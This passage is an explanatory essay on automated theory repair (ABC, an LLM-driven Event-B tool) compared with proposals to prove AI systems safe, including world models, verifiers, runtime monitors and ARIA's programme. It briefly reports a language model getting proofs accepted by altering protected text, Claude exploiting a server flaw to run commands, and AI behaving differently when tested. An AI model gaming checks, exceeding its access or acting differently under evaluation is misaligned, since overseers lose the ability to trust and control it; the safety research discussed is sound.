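The repair also adds the argument to "german" because Datalog requires every variable in a rule's conclusion to appear in its conditions too. A person can interpret dummy1 as "variety" and dummy_default as "resident". The theory then implies that European varieties are white and that Bruce merely lives in Germany. ABC cannot supply this interpretation, and until somebody does, the theory distinguishes two senses of "European" without defining them, so nobody could use it to classify another swan.

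According to Bundy and Li, ABC finds 39 ways to repair this theory. Deleting swan(bruce) would be right if Bruce were another kind of bird. Renaming "european" in the first rule also blocks the proof, but Li and colleagues see no sensible meaning for it in this case. All these repairs agree with the observations, so we cannot use the observations to choose between them. Agreement is such a weak requirement that a theory consisting only of the fact black(bruce), with no rules, would be fault-free.

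### Pruning and ranking

The researchers narrow the choice of repairs in several ways. ABC groups repairs that do not interfere with one another and applies them together. It scores each group by adding the number of repairs in it to the number of faults that would remain, and pursues only the groups with the lowest score. Urbonas, Bundy and colleagues, in *The Use of Max-Sat for Optimal Choice of Automated Theory Repairs*, keep only a Pareto front, discarding any repair that another beats on at least one criterion and matches or beats on the rest. Li, Bundy and Zhu (2022), in *Benchmark based Vitality of Axioms and Preconditions for Datalog Theory Repair*, measure how informative each rule and condition is, so that ABC can change the least informative ones first.

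A similar idea applies to concepts. Li, Bundy and Philalithis (2022), in *Signature Entrenchment and Conceptual Changes in Automated Theory Repair*, score each predicate p by its closeness to the observations:

e(p) = 1 − d(p) / (d_max + 1)

Here d(p) is the smallest number of rules that lead from p to a predicate in the preferred structure, and d_max is the largest such distance in the theory. Predicates with no such path get a separate, low score, and those in the preferred structure score 1. ABC prioritizes changes to predicates with low scores.

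Their version of the penguin theory includes a seagull, and its preferred structure mentions penguins, seagulls, feathers and flying. "Bird" is one rule away from "fly", and d_max is 1, so "bird" scores 1/2 while "fly" and "penguin" score 1. ABC therefore ranks splitting "bird" into flying birds and others above splitting "fly" into ordinary and abnormal flying. The second repair also satisfies the observations, but it is absurd because penguins do not fly in any sense.

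The result depends on which observations the user lists. If the user leaves out the observation that Tweety is a penguin, the formula gives "penguin" 1/3 and "bird" 2/3, so the ranking would favour changing the concept of a penguin, even though the birds themselves have not changed. Li and colleagues want the preferred repairs to be intuitive as well as correct, but they leave that judgement to people and did not test whether people agree with the ranking.

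### Network faults and other applications

The most practical application is root-cause analysis, tracing many failures in a computer network to their common source. Bundy and Li describe a network of small programs called microservices. Two of them ran on the same circuit board, which was full, and a third depended on one of those two. The system log omitted the fact that one program was on that board. The theory also drew on several sources, which used both "ms" and "microservice" for the same concept.

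ABC runs twice, first to correct the theory's description of the network and then to find something for an engineer to change in the network. In the first run, the preferred structure lists the observed failures as things the theory must prove. ABC adds the missing fact and merges the two names, after which the theory correctly predicts the failures. Domain experts choose the best of the repaired theories. In the second run, the same failures become things the theory must not prove, and ABC looks for a change that would prevent them. It proposes that the board should not be full.

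Other applications concern human reasoning. In one game, a player marks one of three boxes to tell a partner which to open. The original rule, to open the marked box, works if only one box contains a prize, but if two do, players often mark the bad box and expect their partner to open the others. ABC repairs the rule by splitting it into one for when good boxes are in the minority and one for when bad boxes are. In another project, a student used reformation to model mistakes in arithmetic.

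Bundy and Li offer these cases as evidence that ABC has diverse uses. They say that a significant set of failures would have refuted this claim, and that every application they tried succeeded. These results show that the operations can produce useful repairs in quite different subjects, but not how often the best repair ranks first or how ABC compares with an expert working alone. In 2018, Li and colleagues had planned a stricter test that would compare ABC with each of the techniques it combines, taking the correct answers from human users or from the repair history of a real ontology.

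The arithmetic project also shows how much a repair depends on the observations. The original theory was correct arithmetic, and the preferred structure contained a pupil's wrong answers, so ABC changed correct rules into faulty ones that produced those answers. This was intended, since the changes revealed the pupil's misconceptions. But ABC would also introduce faults into a correct theory of a braking system if the observations came from a broken sensor.

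### Richer logics and language models

ABC cannot yet reproduce the debate about polyhedra. Bundy and Li think that renaming a predicate could exclude the solid interpretation of the hollow cube, but defining a polyhedron requires functions and statements that something exists, which Datalog lacks. They leave the problem to a version for first-order logic, which has both. Wong, Li and Bundy have extended ABC in this direction in *Automating Theory Repair in First Order Logic*. In first-order logic, however, a prover may search for ever when a statement has no proof, so ABC cannot always confirm that it has removed an unwanted conclusion.

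Language models offer another way to build and repair formal descriptions. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses the language model GPT-5 to translate requirements from ordinary English into Event-B, a formal language that represents a system as states and events. GPT-5 starts with a simple Event-B model and adds detail in stages. Other programs search for counterexamples and try to prove the statements on which the model's correctness depends. When a proof fails, GPT-5 selects a change from a fixed set, such as adding a condition to an event, and the tool accepts the change only if the proof then succeeds.

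Wang and colleagues tested it on 27 systems, with an average of 182 statements to prove for each. It proved 97.86% of the statements and fulfilled 93.79% of the requirements. A requirement counted as fulfilled if the model included it and the related proofs succeeded. The best of the three alternatives, which used counterexamples but not failed proofs to guide its repairs, fulfilled 75.78%. The researchers' own system fulfilled 77.01% when they removed both the staged construction and the guidance on repairs. The average run took 74 minutes.

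This is stronger comparative evidence than Bundy and Li have for ABC. The system can handle general requirements as well as individual observations. However, it still relies on the requirements being consistent with each other, and its proofs cannot show that a formal statement means the same as the English one.

One of the published repairs shows the difficulty. The task was to find the position j of the smallest value of a function f, and the English requirement was that j must lie in the function's domain and f(j) must be the minimum. GPT-5 first wrote that if the search has found a position, f(j) is the minimum. The prover rejected this because f(j) has no meaning when j is outside the domain. The repaired version also assumes that j is in the domain. This makes it provable, but it no longer requires j to be in the domain. The final event in the finished model is defined so that j is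 valid, but a model with an invalid j would also satisfy the repaired statement.

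## Comparison with proposals to prove AI systems safe

Any reader can notice what the repaired requirement about the position j leaves out, and little harm follows if nobody does. Some researchers want much more to depend on such formal descriptions. They propose requiring developers to prove a powerful AI system safe before deploying it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named this family of proposals and gave it a common structure. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned of catastrophic risk. They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing is also unreliable if a system can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

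### The parts of a safety guarantee

A guaranteed safe system needs three things besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model

A sorting program needs no world model, because its specification concerns only its input and output. But whether medical advice harms a patient depends on what happens after the program gives it. For a diagnosis system, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a model of human physiology and disease, and of the outside factors that contribute to illness.

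"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each part of its framework by how much safety they would provide. A world model could be a black-box simulator, a model that experts have fully audited, or one proved consistent with the laws of physics. A verifier could run a few improvised tests or supply a proof short enough for people to read. A strong guarantee can be a proof that failure is impossible or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper says that collective deliberation should ideally decide what probability is acceptable.

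The world model itself may be wrong, and the guarantee should reflect this. Suppose that the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, and that a proof covers n steps. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the system acts once a minute, the proof guarantees only a 59% chance that the system stays safe for a full year. The true chance may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof cannot show that.

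Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup system if observations conflict with the world model. A self-driving car cannot just switch off its controller at speed, so the backup must be able to bring it to a safe state. The backup therefore needs its own specification and must assume less about the road.

### Code that carries a proof

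The year before, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published a more sweeping plan, *Provably safe systems* (2023). It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. The plan would add computer chips that run only such programs, and secure hardware that checks a rule before it allows a physical action.

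In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the design software, the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, so the attack could be stopped at any stage.

AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. People would write the proof checker and, with help from AI, the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro point to an existing checker that is only 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the proofs.

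They call this the only path to controllable general AI and support the claim with Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

That is correct in principle for a fully described computer with a finite number of states, although the proof may be too long for anyone to find. The inference fails for the physical world, because a missing proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation, and something the axioms omit may prevent it. In ABC's terms, the theory would then have an insufficiency and need repair.

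### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme's web page gives its budget as £59 million. Dalrymple led the programme until 2026, when co-author Nora Ammann took over.

ARIA originally planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI that would build models and proofs, and then to demonstrate the results in physical settings such as energy grids and supply chains. The programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which would check its outputs against a specification.

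ARIA has since changed all three plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the specialised AI team because he expected that ordinary frontier models would soon acquire many of the same abilities. The £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools instead. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications, though the first-round projects continued. One first-round team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

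In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites an earlier American programme in which testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and formally verified software withstood them. That software included seL4, a small operating-system kernel. ARIA's 2026 funding call sought some teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

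The toolkit is still under development and the programme runs until the end of 2027, so it hasn't yet shown that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a powerful AI. Its first applications are closer to Bundy's field than the original plan was. His group was already verifying programs and a microprocessor design in the 1990s, but it used hand-written methods, whereas ARIA relies on teams of AI agents.

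### Shared structure and different aims

Neither paper cites Bundy, nor does the reading list in Ammann's thesis. Bundy's 2017 article and his 2023 paper with Li could not cite either paper because they appeared earlier. The comparison is therefore an interpretation and does not show influence in either direction. The two bodies of work do have some common origins. Dalrymple and colleagues trace their three-part structure to the General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and name automated theorem proving and planning among the fields they draw on.

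In both Bundy's proof planning and the proposals to prove AI systems safe, an untrusted program proposes something and a small trusted program checks it. Bundy's planner could make mistakes, but it had no aims of its own. Tegmark and Omohundro want the check to hold against a superintelligent adversary, which is much harder. The language model that repaired Isabelle proofs sometimes got a file accepted by changing protected text, though it wasn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Ammann adds that whoever receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

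| | Bundy's work | Dalrymple and colleagues | Tegmark and Omohundro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is proved | A theorem, or that a program or circuit meets its specification | That the AI's effects on the world stay within agreed limits | That software and hardware obey fixed rules |
| Must people understand the AI? | Yes: it should explain its reasoning to users | No, but they should ideally understand the world model | They need to understand only the specification and the proof checker |
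| Who writes the specification? | The user or engineer | People, ideally through public deliberation, possibly with AI drafts | People, with help from AI |
| What if the world model is wrong? | ABC repairs it to fit new observations | A monitor detects the conflict and a backup takes over | Redundant sensors help to detect faults and attacks |
| What is the user told? | When the system is outside its competence, and why it reached its answer | Mainly the assumptions and the guarantee, which outsiders can audit | That a proof exists, which a machine can check |

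The last row shows where Bundy asks for more. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a specification that requires an AI to explain its actions, but their scheme doesn't depend on one. Omohundro has argued in an online comment that makers of self-driving vehicles should supply machine-checkable certificates of their safety analyses. A regulator could accept such a certificate, but a passenger could not use it to judge whether the car was about to make a mistake.

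### A warning system without a moon

The moon once set off a real missile warning system, as Bundy recalls. The theory below is an invented illustration of how that could happen without any error in the reasoning. Object 1 is the moon and object 2 is a missile that the operators launched as a test:

```
echo(X) and rising(X)  ⟹  missile(X)
echo(object1)
rising(object1)
echo(object2)
rising(object2)
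```

The radar receives echoes from both a missile and the moon, and both are rising, so the theory proves that both are missiles. A proof checker would accept the proof about the moon because every step follows from the rule and the facts. The designers never considered that anything except a missile could rise and return an echo.

Once the operators learn what object 1 was, they can add missile(object1) to the things the theory must not prove, and keep missile(object2) among those it must. A repair of the kind Bundy and Li describe could then give "echo" a second argument:

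```
echo(X, short) and rising(X)  ⟹  missile(X)
echo(object1, long)
rising(object1)
echo(object2, short)
rising(object2)
```

As with the swan, a person would have to say what the labels mean, which here is the time the echo takes to return. A radar signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the moon and back, and about a fiftieth of a second for a missile 3,000 kilometres away. The theory now classifies both objects correctly, but it would still classify a flock of geese as a missile, because their echo also returns quickly.

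The repair depends on someone finding out that the alarm was false. If the response is automatic, they may find out only after the war has started.

The monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues propose could act sooner, but only if it measures something that distinguishes the moon from a missile. A monitor that checked the length of the delay would detect the error, because no missile could be so far away, but one that checked only for an echo and upward movement would miss it. It is also unclear what the backup should do, since a car can pull over but a warning system that stops issuing alerts might miss an attack. The safest course is probably to tell a person that the system can no longer interpret what it is detecting, which is the warning Bundy asks for.

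### Modelling the world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that missing knowledge of this kind is normal. Physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they had them, he writes, it would be very difficult to obtain models and starting data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world.

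Biology is a particularly hard case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of the proposals would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. This is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's virus scenario, in which software must prove a new molecule safe for humans. It matters less for a synthesiser that only has to reject a fixed list of known pathogens, because it can compare sequences without predicting their effects in the body.

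*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that safety proofs would remain relevant after physical theory is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. But they concede that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

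They make three other arguments against the general objection. A world model can include uncertainty, so a poor model produces a weaker guarantee. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The argument from dangerous AI is the weakest, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to success, while a safety proof must cover every route to harm. Allowing for uncertainty helps with known gaps, such as how a pedestrian will move, because the model can include several possible movements and the verifier can check them all. But if the model allows too many possibilities, no moving car will be provably safe. Designers also can't easily assign a probability to something they haven't thought of, such as the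 moon. The point about explicit assumptions is sound, because stating them lets other people look for what is missing.

In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI with much greater mathematical ability. He has been right about AI's mathematical ability, but better mathematics does not supply missing measurements of cells or people.

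### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss at length how hard it is to specify harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could specify something easier to measure instead, but a capable AI may satisfy the measure without avoiding the harm.

Under one definition, offered as a starting point, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes have values from 0 to 1, and a program recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.6 when another would have achieved 0.8. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. The definition is precise, but someone still has to choose the default and put a number on the patient's health. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*,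 Belle and Marcus (2026) warn that formal approaches may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

Proponents reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal account of what the AI should do, and that AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with properties that are easy to state, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Proving such properties is useful in itself, since verified software could have prevented the incident in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. But this approach avoids the objection by guaranteeing less, and it would not stop an intruder who persuaded an employee to hand over a password.

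### Verifying neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that large neural networks are probably too messy to verify. They would use networks to learn and then convert what the networks had learned into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool produced Python code that did the same, and a verification language called Dafny proved that the code worked for all numbers. By contrast, nobody knows how to write a language model's abilities as ordinary code, and most of those abilities have no specification as clear as that of addition.

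Dalrymple and colleagues can leave the network unchanged, because their verifier can check its outputs or the system around it. For instance, engineers can specify that a car must avoid collisions, even though they cannot define correct pedestrian recognition for every image. This suits large networks better, but a proof about collisions needs a model of the road and the people on it, so the world model is again the difficult part.

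For networks that control physical systems, Ammann also proposes certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number always falls as the system runs, the system settles into a stable state. A second network can learn a suitable function for a system such as a power grid, and a trusted program can then check it.

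### What cheaper proofs change

The labor required has long been a major obstacle to formal verification. The proof of seL4 took enormous human effort, and Ammann notes that the work has historically grown too fast as systems get larger. AI that finds proofs can remove much of this labor for software and hardware with clear specifications. It also makes certificates for neural controllers easier to find. This weakens Hatfield-Dodds's objection that verified software would be uncompetitive with generally capable AI, but only for tasks that verified software can do.

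Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a world model true or a specification complete. If anything, truth and completeness become more important, because people will rely on many more proofs without reading them. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and part of her programme is developing ways for people to audit both. The tools are meant to reveal hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. They would have helped the designers of the warning system only if the cases they revealed had included the moon.
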